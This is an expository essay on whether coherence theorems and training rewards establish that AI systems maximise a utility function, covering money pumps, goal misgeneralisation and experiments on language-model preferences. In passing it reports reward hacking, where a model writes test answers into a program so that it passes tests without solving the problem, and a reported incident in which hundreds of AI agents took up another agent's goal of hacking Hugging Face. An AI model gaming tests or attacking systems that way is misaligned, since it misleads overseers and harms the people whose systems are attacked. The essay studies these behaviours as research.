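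Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues for all four axioms, including with a pump in which an agent's gaps force it into the loss. The pump assumes that the rational choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Once A is unavailable, it can't count against A−, so Gustafsson places the mistake at the first step. EJT replies that the coherence argument is a prediction about machines, so it requires that advanced AI will ignore the options it has turned down. An AI that can remember earlier offers need not ignore them. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so if the argument for Completeness fails, they don't apply to agents with gaps.

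### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky's essay gives Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument behind its demonstrations. It concerns policies for acting on observations. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem is that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances.

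Suppose the robot must pick a route before it knows whether the traffic is light or heavy. The centre scores 1 in light traffic and 0 in heavy, the ring road scores 0.75 in both, and a bypass scores 0.9 in light traffic and 0.2 in heavy. Neither the centre nor the ring road alone dominates the bypass, but taking the centre 60% of the time and the ring road 40% does, because this mixed policy averages 0.9 in light traffic and 0.3 in heavy. As the theorem implies, no probability of light traffic makes the bypass the best choice, because the ring road has a higher expected score than the bypass when that probability is below about 79%, and the centre does when it is above about 67%.

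The example assumes that the robot already has scores. As EJT points out, the theorem likewise assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive. It shows that a robot that has scores and avoids dominated policies must act as if it had probabilities, but not that a robot must have scores. A robot with a preferential gap between wet parcels and late ones doesn't have them.

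EJT concludes that there are no coherence theorems in the strict sense: theorems stating that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. The representation theorems are not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a net loss, but they place no limits on preferences. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from other conditions on belief and is not about losses or preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but EJT finds that he ignored Completeness and Continuity.

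Several commenters replied that this is a dispute over a word. They argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly about coherence in some sense, and one compared EJT's title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because some voting systems don't meet the theorems' assumptions. EJT doesn't object to looser uses of the phrase "coherence theorem". But the coherence argument needs a premise that connects violations of the axioms to losses, and theorems that count only in the looser sense don't supply one.

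Critics also said that hardly anyone believes every advanced AI will satisfy the axioms everywhere. A system could violate them in situations that never matter. EJT answers that he is denying the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as a maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The robot with a gap seems to be a counterexample to that claim if it follows his policy, so on this point he is right about the substance as well as the wording.

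### Whether an agent would close its gaps

Even if gaps in an agent's preferences don't cause losses, the agent might gain by filling them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) models an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. One member, John, ranks pepperoni pizza above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. The other, David, ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

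John and David can do better by signing a contract. Suppose that each year they turn down 20 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 40 from anchovy to pepperoni. If John gives up all his vetoes on the first swap and David gives up half of his on the second, 20 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom 20 times. Wentworth and Lorell infer that agents with gaps of this kind in their preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that only utility maximisers have no such incentive. They describe the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, and note that it assumes that the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

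EJT discusses this assumption in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. The committee could compare whole sequences of trades instead of using vetoes, and reject a sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If John and David know that taking anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they will make both swaps without a contract, and they can still lack a preference between anchovy and mushroom. If they don't know this, they can't tell that they are missing anything, so they have no reason to change.

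A designer who can foresee the trades might still complete the preferences of an agent that can't. But this reduces the losses only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B. Half the time, if it picks B, it can later swap it for an improved A. The other half, if it picks A, it can later swap it for an improved B. An agent that always picks A misses the improvement half the time, and so does one that picks at random. If the first case instead arises 60% of the time, an agent that always picks B misses the improvement only 40% of the time.

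Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more generally that an agent doesn't need complete preferences to avoid accepting a sure loss or giving up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. It can do so by reasoning backwards from the end and following a rule: among the plans that its preferences permit, it chooses any that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage.

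But an agent that avoids losses by remembering its past choices may come to act as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A for B, the robot must refuse A−, just as it would if it preferred B. EJT accepts that a wide enough range of past choices would have this effect, but says this might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen shows that the effect has a limit, even when the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen. Suppose we can sort all the options into groups, such as wet deliveries and dry ones, so that the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups. Then the number of options it chooses between arbitrarily never falls below the number of groups. With two groups, the agent can still choose either the best wet delivery or the best dry one.

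A commenter objected that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. For Petersen, what matters is that both plans were permissible at the start. Someone who has only a log of the agent's choices may not be able to tell, because a single run can fit a complete ranking. Engineers can reset the agent and run it again. If it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, and slightly improving A doesn't change this, its preferences are still incomplete.

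However, the gap may not be permanent. EJT concedes that an agent might have no reason to preserve its gaps, because filling one wouldn't lead it to make any choice it now disprefers. The robot doesn't need to complete its preferences to avoid losses, but this argument doesn't rule out that it will.

### What counts as a loss

After three swaps, the robot had its original slot and 3 units less charge. To call this a loss, we must already assume that the robot prefers more charge to less, and that having the on-time slot at the end is no better for it than having it at the start. Otherwise it may have lost nothing, like Ngo's traveller if she enjoys round trips. A ball rolling round a looped pipe also returns to where it started with less energy, but it hasn't been exploited, because it had no preference for keeping that energy.

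EJT makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who held that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour. EJT argues that we can't predict whether a system that pays to trade in circles will change its behaviour until we say what its preferences are about.

An analyst can therefore use the coherence argument to check an attribution, but not to make the first one. Suppose she has inferred the robot's cycle from three separate tests, and has independent evidence that it saves charge whenever it can. Together, the two attributions imply that it will waste charge in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, so she has reason to doubt one of them and to run the pump as a test. If the robot doesn't spend charge to get the early slot, she should revise her account of how it ranks the slots or how it plans. But to design the test, she must already have decided what the robot's options were, which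 outcomes counted as the same, and what would show that it preferred one to another. An argument from losses can't supply these parts of a bridge principle, because nothing counts as a loss without them.

### Pressure without a guarantee

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker version of the argument, in which incoherence creates incentives for change but doesn't guarantee it. A system that notices its own inconsistency may reform itself, designers may correct it, and more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Any behaviour fits some utility function, but these incentives can still matter because they can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

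Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program has internal preferences for saving money and for better memberships, but weighs them differently in each comparison, then it has a reason to change by its own standards, even if an outside observer could find a utility function that fits its purchases.

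Grace expects such changes to be modest. A system that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between 10 and 15 blue balls is likely to settle on a rate of about 12, and much less likely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. Once it has settled on a rate, it no longer works against itself and will probably pursue its original aims more effectively, so Grace thinks coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour.

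The strength of the pressure towards coherence is unclear. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so in their case the pressure has not been overwhelming. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, and that it isn't clear when something inside a system should count as a preference. Even if a system has no preferences, its owner may lose by its behaviour. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you and the AI together could have done better. That gives you a reason to change the AI, but the loss is defined by your preferences and doesn't show that the AI has any.

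### Next-word predictors

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are exploitable in principle because they are next-word predictors. Such a system selects the action description most likely to follow the prompt, which is different from selecting the action with the highest expected value. Goldstein concludes that its stated probabilities will expose it to bets it is certain to lose, and that its choices will be intransitive.

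Accurate prediction can produce a cycle. Suppose a third of the people who wrote a model's training text rank three holidays in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the model gives the most likely answer to each question, its answers form a cycle, like the votes of Bales's board, even though no single author has cyclic preferences.

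To exploit this model, someone would have to start a new conversation for each swap. Suppose the model starts with holiday A and accepts C in exchange. The conversation now fits only authors who prefer C to A. If the model then swaps C for B, the conversation fits only authors who prefer B to C and C to A, and they would refuse to go back to A. A model that accurately predicts the rest of the conversation will therefore never trade B for A.

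The model may have predicted perfectly what people say about holidays, and we can't count the money as its loss unless we have grounds for thinking that it prefers money to nothing. The cycle counts against a bridge principle on which a model prefers whatever answer it is most likely to give, but it doesn't rule out preferences identified in other ways, such as by finding internal values that affect the model's choices across many tasks. The example also depends on the model's probabilities being predictions of text. Developers train most chat models further by scoring their answers, and after that the probabilities no longer simply estimate how a text would continue.

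## Whether training supplies the missing link

When developers score a chat model's answers, training adjusts the model to raise the scores, so the scoring function is an obvious candidate for the model's utility function. The argument is that training selects policies for reward, so the trained system maximises the reward function. A function that a system maximises is its utility function, so the reward function is the system's utility function. If this is right, engineers can learn the courier robot's preferences from their own code, and we have a bridge principle without experimenting on the robot.

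Roughly speaking, training selects for reward. The resulting policy scores well on the training episodes, though a better one may exist, but this by itself doesn't establish how the policy will behave in other episodes.

The last step is doubtful even for a robot that always earns the highest possible reward. Suppose the engineers speed up training by adding 0.1 points for every street the robot gets closer to the address and subtracting 0.1 for every street it gets further away. From a start eight streets away, every route that ends at the address earns the same total bonus of 0.8, so the best route stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result in 1999. As utilities for whole trips, the old and new reward functions differ only by a constant, so they represent the same preferences. As utilities for single steps, they represent different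 preferences, because only the new one assigns value to progress. The reward function can therefore serve as a utility function only after someone decides what counts as an outcome.

### A thousand red doors

The main difficulty is inferring that a system maximises reward from the fact that training selected it for reward. Suppose the engineers train the robot in 1,000 episodes, giving it 1 point for leaving the parcel at the address on the label. In every episode, the only red door on the street belongs to that address. A function that gives 1 point for leaving the parcel at a red door would then give every possible drive in those episodes the same score as the engineers' function.

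Training uses only the scores. If the engineers had loaded the red-door function by mistake, and everything else had stayed the same, they would have produced the same robot. But according to the argument, it would have had a different utility function.

The two functions give different results when a parcel is addressed to a blue door and there is a red door across the street. The robot's choice depends on which features its network came to rely on, and the 1,000 scores are consistent with either function.

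Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation. Their definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment, and that its behaviour be more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is following a policy with no goal.

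The effect extended beyond position. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

It can be hard to tell from the score whether an agent has learned the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

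Langosco and colleagues also found different proxies inside a single agent. Its network had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Further experiments suggested that the actor had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end of the level, while the critic had learned to value a location. An engineer who read the agent's utilities from the critic, the natural place to look for them, could therefore have mispredicted the actor's moves.

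### How rare the blue doors can be

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose one of the robot's 1,000 training addresses has a blue door. A robot that always goes to the red door averages 0.999 points per episode, and one that follows the label averages 1. Training that stops once the average is within 0.001 of the best possible could produce either robot. More generally, they prove that if the share of training situations that distinguish two goals is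 no larger than the tolerated shortfall in average score, some policy can pass training and still pursue the wrong goal perfectly afterwards. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

Simulated mice were also trained to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese off the dish. So no single proportion of exceptions seems to be safe in every case.

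Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy uses regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward in a situation falls short of the best achievable there. An adversary picks the situations in which the current policy has the most regret, rather than drawing episodes from a fixed mix. A robot that goes to red doors has a regret of 1 whenever the address has a blue door, so the adversary would keep choosing blue-door addresses until the robot changed its behavior. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of the situations considered.

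This comes close to what the argument from training needs. Engineers who achieved it could say the robot acts almost like a maximiser of their reward function throughout a stated range. They would still have to include blue doors in that range and make sure the reward was correct there. They would also have shown nothing about what happens inside the robot. Existing methods fall short of the theorem too. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner mazes when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, but one did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests, where the best achievable score was hard to estimate.

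### Predicting goals from a training history

A fuller account of a system's training might determine what the system will pursue, even if the reward function doesn't. Levine thinks a theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Brown and Young built a small theory of this kind for their maze agents. In their model, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training on a goal object raises the values of its features until the object's value reaches a target.

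In a simplified version, all feature values start at 0 and change at the same speed, and the target is 4. Training on a red cross gives red and the cross shape a value of 2 each. When the engineers then train the agent on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to the diamond shape. The red diamond is now worth 3 + 1 = 4, but the red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent should prefer the cross to the object that its latest reward function rewards.

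Brown and Young observed the effects behind this calculation. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and a feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable and limited how much value new features gained. Their agents learned shapes more readily than colours, so the full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two, and it did better than the alternatives they tried, including a model based only on the last goal.

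This is a better candidate for a bridge principle than equating reward with utility, because its predictions can be tested. The evidence for it is still limited. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, and all the agents were of one kind, trained by one algorithm in small mazes. The model also assumes that the values of features can be added together, which might not hold for more complicated goals.

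### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Doors, coins and crosses are all in the agent's environment, but an agent could also pursue the score itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" for a high-scoring agent that reliably chooses the score over the task, whether or not it represents reward anywhere in its network.

The argument against expecting such agents starts from policy-gradient training, in which the reward for an action determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens the tendencies that produced it. Suppose the courier robot's depot has a button that adds 10 points. If the robot never presses the button during training, no reward from it strengthens the tendency to press it. If the reward function were the robot's utility function, a robot that knew about the button would head straight for it, but the trained robot may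 drive past. If the robot presses the button by accident during training, the 10 points will make it more likely to do so again. The outcome therefore depends on what the robot tried during training as well as on the reward function.

People sometimes cite reward hacking as evidence that language models pursue reward, but it can have another explanation. For example, a model might write the answers to a set of tests into a program instead of solving the problem. The model has found an unintended way to score, but it could equally have learned to pursue passing tests as to pursue reward. To tell the difference, engineers would have to offer it a choice between passing tests that don't count towards its score and scoring points without passing any tests.

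In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replies that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One reason is that training can produce a network that learns from reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and engineers randomly choose which is which before each session. If the network can see its past rewards, training will favour trying both levers and staying with the better one. The network can keep doing this after the engineers freeze its parameters. A courier robot that sees its score during a shift might similarly learn to do whatever raises the score, including pressing the button.

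Other systems plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and they seem to aim at reward as they predict it. But a planner trained on the 1,000 red doors might predict reward at red doors. So Turner's argument doesn't cover every trained system, and the replies don't restore the general bridge principle. Whether a system aims at reward depends on how it works and what it observes, which engineers have to find out in each case.

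### What evolution selects for

The same problem arises for animals. De Font Reaulx describes two demands on reward in models of natural agents: that it be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. Biologists face a related question about fitness, because natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and biologists often describe those organisms as if they were trying to do so.

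Alan Grafen, a biologist, tried to prove that this description is justified. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) and later work, he connected the Price equation to an optimisation program. The Price equation expresses how selection changes the average of a trait through the covariance between that trait and reproductive success. An optimisation program specifies which strategies are available to an organism and what quantity it would maximise. Grafen argued that every organism uses the best available strategy if and only if selection changes no gene frequencies and would favour no possible new variant.

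Training has a partial counterpart to this, since the algorithm has nothing left to select when no change to the parameters would raise the average score. But training normally explores only small changes to the current network, so a policy can stop improving while a very different one would score higher. Grafen's links also concern success in the environment where selection takes place. A robot that goes to red doors is optimal in the 1,000 episodes, so even with a perfect link between selection and optimality, we could not infer what it does at a blue door.

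Langosco and colleagues make the same point about people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They also note that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn more of the true reward if it is trained on a proxy. An animal that looks for rich food may leave more descendants than one that tries to work out how every meal affects its reproduction, so selection can favour a system because it pursues a proxy rather than the outcome being selected for.

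In one respect, ordinary training fits expected utility better than evolution does. Suppose one kind of plant leaves 2 descendants every year, while another leaves 4 in wet years and an average of 0.5 in dry ones. If wet and dry years are equally common, the second kind has the higher average, 2.25. But over one wet year and one dry year, the first kind multiplies by 4 and the second by 2, so the first takes over in the long run. Ordinary training adds rewards instead of multiplying them, so it favours the gamble with the higher average.

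In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha separates treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, as biologists do when they talk about what Mother Nature prefers. The argument from reward to utility seems to confuse the trained system with the training process in the same way. A reward function describes how training ranks policies, but it needn't describe how the resulting policy ranks outcomes.

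Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. Some genes break this condition, such as the t-haplotype in mice, which gets into far more than half of a male's offspring but can make males with two copies sterile. Training favours unity in one way, because the algorithm adjusts all the parameters to raise the same score and no part of the network can reproduce at the expense of the rest. But developers train language models in stages, first to predict text and then to earn high ratings or pass tests. Brown and Young's results suggest that what a system learns in one stage can survive into the next and compete with what it learns there. The actor and critic in CoinRun learned different proxies even within one stage.

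The forum essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* draws the stronger conclusion that selection generally produces habits of thought that were associated with success in particular contexts, rather than one fixed utility function. Its evidence is that fear, play and friendship helped animals to reproduce, yet animals seem to value them for their own sake. Commenters replied that a system's habits may conflict less as it develops, and that people could always build a maximiser by adding a loop that scores plans and picks the best. The second reply is correct, but the utility function would then come from the loop's design and would not be inferred from training.

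### What good performance reveals

We could start from how well a system performs rather than how it was trained. A thermostat connected to a heater keeps a room warm, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it will chill the room further whenever the temperature drops. Levine uses this example to show why a system that kept succeeding after such changes would need to track how its environment works.

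Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this idea into a theorem in 2024. As Levine sets it out, the environment is a network of variables that affect one another, and the agent makes a decision that affects its utility but not the other variables that affect utility. Experimenters change some of these variables or hide them from the agent, and tell it what they have done. If they know the utility function and the agent's regret is at most δ under every change in a large family, they can use the agent's choices to recover an approximate causal model of everything relevant to utility. This holds for almost all environments that satisfy some technical conditions. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and when δ is 0 the model is exact.

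The method finds the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose engineers make traffic in the town centre light with probability α and heavy otherwise, and tell the robot α. A parcel sent through the centre is always late in heavy traffic. In light traffic it is early with some probability c and late otherwise. The engineers want to learn c from the robot. A parcel sent by the ring road is always on time. With utilities of 1 for early, 0.75 for on time and 0 for late, the robot should switch to the centre when α × c reaches 0.75. If it switches at α = 5/6, then c = 0.9.

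The calculation depends on the utility of an on-time parcel. If that utility were 0.6, the same switch would imply c = 0.72. So the engineers still can't separate the robot's goal from its beliefs using its choices alone. They could estimate the utility separately by offering the robot gambles on arrival times at stated odds, but they would have to assume that it believed the odds.

The theorem also defines regret relative to a utility function that the experimenters supply. A robot with low regret under every change already acts almost like a maximiser of that function across those changes, so the attribution is part of what the theorem assumes. A robot that goes to red doors would have high regret once the engineers changed the colours, and the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem does not show that the recovered model exists as a separate part of the agent, either.

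In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. If an agent can handle a large enough family of such goals, we can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For goals that chain n smaller goals together, the bound on the error in each estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so going from 25 smaller goals to 100 halves it. This holds even for agents that usually fail. But the experimenters give the agent its goals, so we can't infer what the agent itself prefers from what it knows about its environment.

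### Scattered and systematic errors

If capable systems pursue proxies, they should fail in a consistent direction, as the robot does when it goes to the red door every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent language models' failures are. They asked models the same question many times and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one another. They measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

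Suppose one robot always stops 2 metres to the right of the correct door, while another stops 2 metres to the left half the time and 2 metres to the right otherwise. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first robot's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second robot's average position is right, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A different target would explain the first robot's mistakes but not the second's.

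Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

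*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment by Hägele and colleagues doesn't settle their conclusion. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning was more incoherent. They partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. But a model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors.

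RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that larger models were more coherent in most settings. It also objects to measuring incoherence as a share of error. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as very coherent. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also combines failures with different causes and remedies.

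The choice of tasks matters more for attributing utility. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully misspecified. The robot that goes to red doors would also show no bias in a test where every address had a red door. The researchers expect bias to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, so their results don't rule out that the same models pursue proxies elsewhere. A model can also make scattered errors and still have a stable ranking. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as expected from fixed values plus noise.

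These models all date from 2025, and newer systems have carried out long tasks with a consistent aim. Levine cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It is hard to describe so many agents working towards the same end as scattered error, though one incident can't show how common such failures are. Another AI agent had supplied the goal. Someone who knew only the reward function used in training would probably not have predicted it, because the agents' goals also depended on the messages they received.

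## Experiments on the preferences of language models

Researchers can easily give a language model thousands of choices and fit a utility function to its answers. They first have to decide which parts of the exchange count as options, outcomes and preferences, so every such experiment relies on a bridge principle, even if the researchers don't state it.

### Paired choices and a fitted utility

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and told each model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. In terms of utility theory, the options were the two labels, the outcomes were the descriptions, and the preference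 was how often the model picked each description.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs. The procedure asks about roughly 9,000 of them by default and fits a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of picking x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model should pick the parrot Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time. If its answers about parrots are more erratic and the parrot's standard deviation is 2, the figure falls to 67%. The formula resembles the softmax rule, but it lets some outcomes be noisier than others.

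Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and these correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs. Utilities fitted to coin tosses were correct in 50.3%. For the largest models, preference cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of triples. Accuracy also had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test used as the measure of scale. Part of this trend may reflect comprehension, since a model that barely follows the question can't answer it consistently.

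These results support the claim that a utility function predicts a model's future choices when those choices resemble the ones used to fit it. The held-out pairs used the same 500 descriptions and the same question as the pairs used for fitting, much as Brown and Young's held-out pairs came from the same mazes.

The experiment also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery as though it were another outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the prizes. The mismatch tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

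This test requires more than the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do. Suppose a model considers $40 for certain as good as an even gamble between $100 and $0. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, the utility of $40 is halfway between those of $0 and $100 by construction. On the Thurstonian scale, its position depends on how often the model picks $40 over $0 and $100 over $40, and it could be anywhere in between. A small mismatch is therefore evidence both that the model averages utilities and that the two scales agree, but a large one might only show that the scales differ.

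The researchers used probes to predict the fitted utilities from a network's activity. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but almost as well as the fitted utilities themselves on one with 70 billion. But being able to read a value from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

One intervention came closer to testing whether a model uses the values attributed to it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its accuracy in predicting the assembly's majority preferences from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked how often it named the outcome with the highest utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. This suggests that the new preferences affected more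 than the model's A-or-B answers. But fine-tuning doesn't change one stored value while leaving the model's beliefs intact, so the experiment falls short of the evidence that the inner-state reading needs.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also find that the utilities of more capable models are more alike, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. That explanation is compatible with a deflationary reading, on which the models report evaluations common in their training text. A utility function could fit a model's stated preferences well whether the model holds those evaluations or only reproduces them.

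### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a rough measure of Completeness, on the grounds that larger models are less often indifferent. But Completeness allows indifference and rules out only preferential gaps, and a question that accepts only A or B can't distinguish the two. The researchers swap the labels for half the replies, so a model that picks the parrot over the mug in 10 of 20 replies may be indifferent, have a preferential gap or always answer A. Looking at each order separately would reveal whether the model always answers A, but not whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

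Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models in two settings, each of which produced a ranking of 16 values. In the first, models said which of two abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they put first. In the second, they chose between two actions in a moral dilemma, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. In some versions, models could decline to choose by answering that their preference was equal or that it depended.

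Many models took the chance. In the abstract setting, the share of such neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Allowing them also changed how well the two rankings matched:

- When both settings forced a choice, the correlation between the rankings varied widely from model to model.
- When only the abstract setting allowed neutral answers, and the researchers discarded them, the match improved. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
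- When both settings allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

Whether a researcher reports that a model acts on its stated values could therefore depend on which answers she accepts. The middle result suggests that the models have some firm priorities, which weak comparisons obscure. The last result limits what we can predict from those priorities, since a model in ordinary use can usually say that the answer depends on the details.

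"It depends" may also be the right answer. Whether truthfulness should come before privacy depends on whose secret is at stake, just as the value of a refund depended on whether the customer was honest. Researchers could supply the missing details and ask the model again. If it then chooses firmly, it gave its earlier answer because the outcome was described too vaguely. If it still declines to choose, and continues to decline when they slightly improve one option, it has a preferential gap.

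### Testing the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models against the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms before fitting utilities. They wrote decision problems for each axiom and scored each model by the share of its decisions that complied. Models that generated reasoning before answering consistently scored higher than those that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues considered models that answered immediately too inconsistent for the rest of the study, which fits utilities mainly to Qwen-3-4B, a small reasoning model.

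In that part, the model chose between a sure sum of money and a gamble, and the researchers took its preference to be how often it gambled. For example, the model could take $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The researchers assumed that x dollars have a utility of x^ρ, where ρ measures the model's attitude to risk. If ρ is 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 10 and the sure sum has a utility of 5, so the model should gamble. If ρ is 0.5, the values are 1 and about 2.2, so it should take the $5. The gamble becomes the better choice when ρ is above about 0.77. The fitted value for Qwen-3-4B was close to 1, and the model gambled in almost exactly the cases where the gamble had the higher expected payoff.

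The model did differ from an ideal chooser when the odds were unknown. It nearly always preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a similar bet with an unknown chance. A single choice of this kind doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because the model may believe the unknown chance is below 50%. It would violate them if the model still preferred the known bet after the experimenter swapped the winning and losing results, because the two unknown chances can't both be below 50%.

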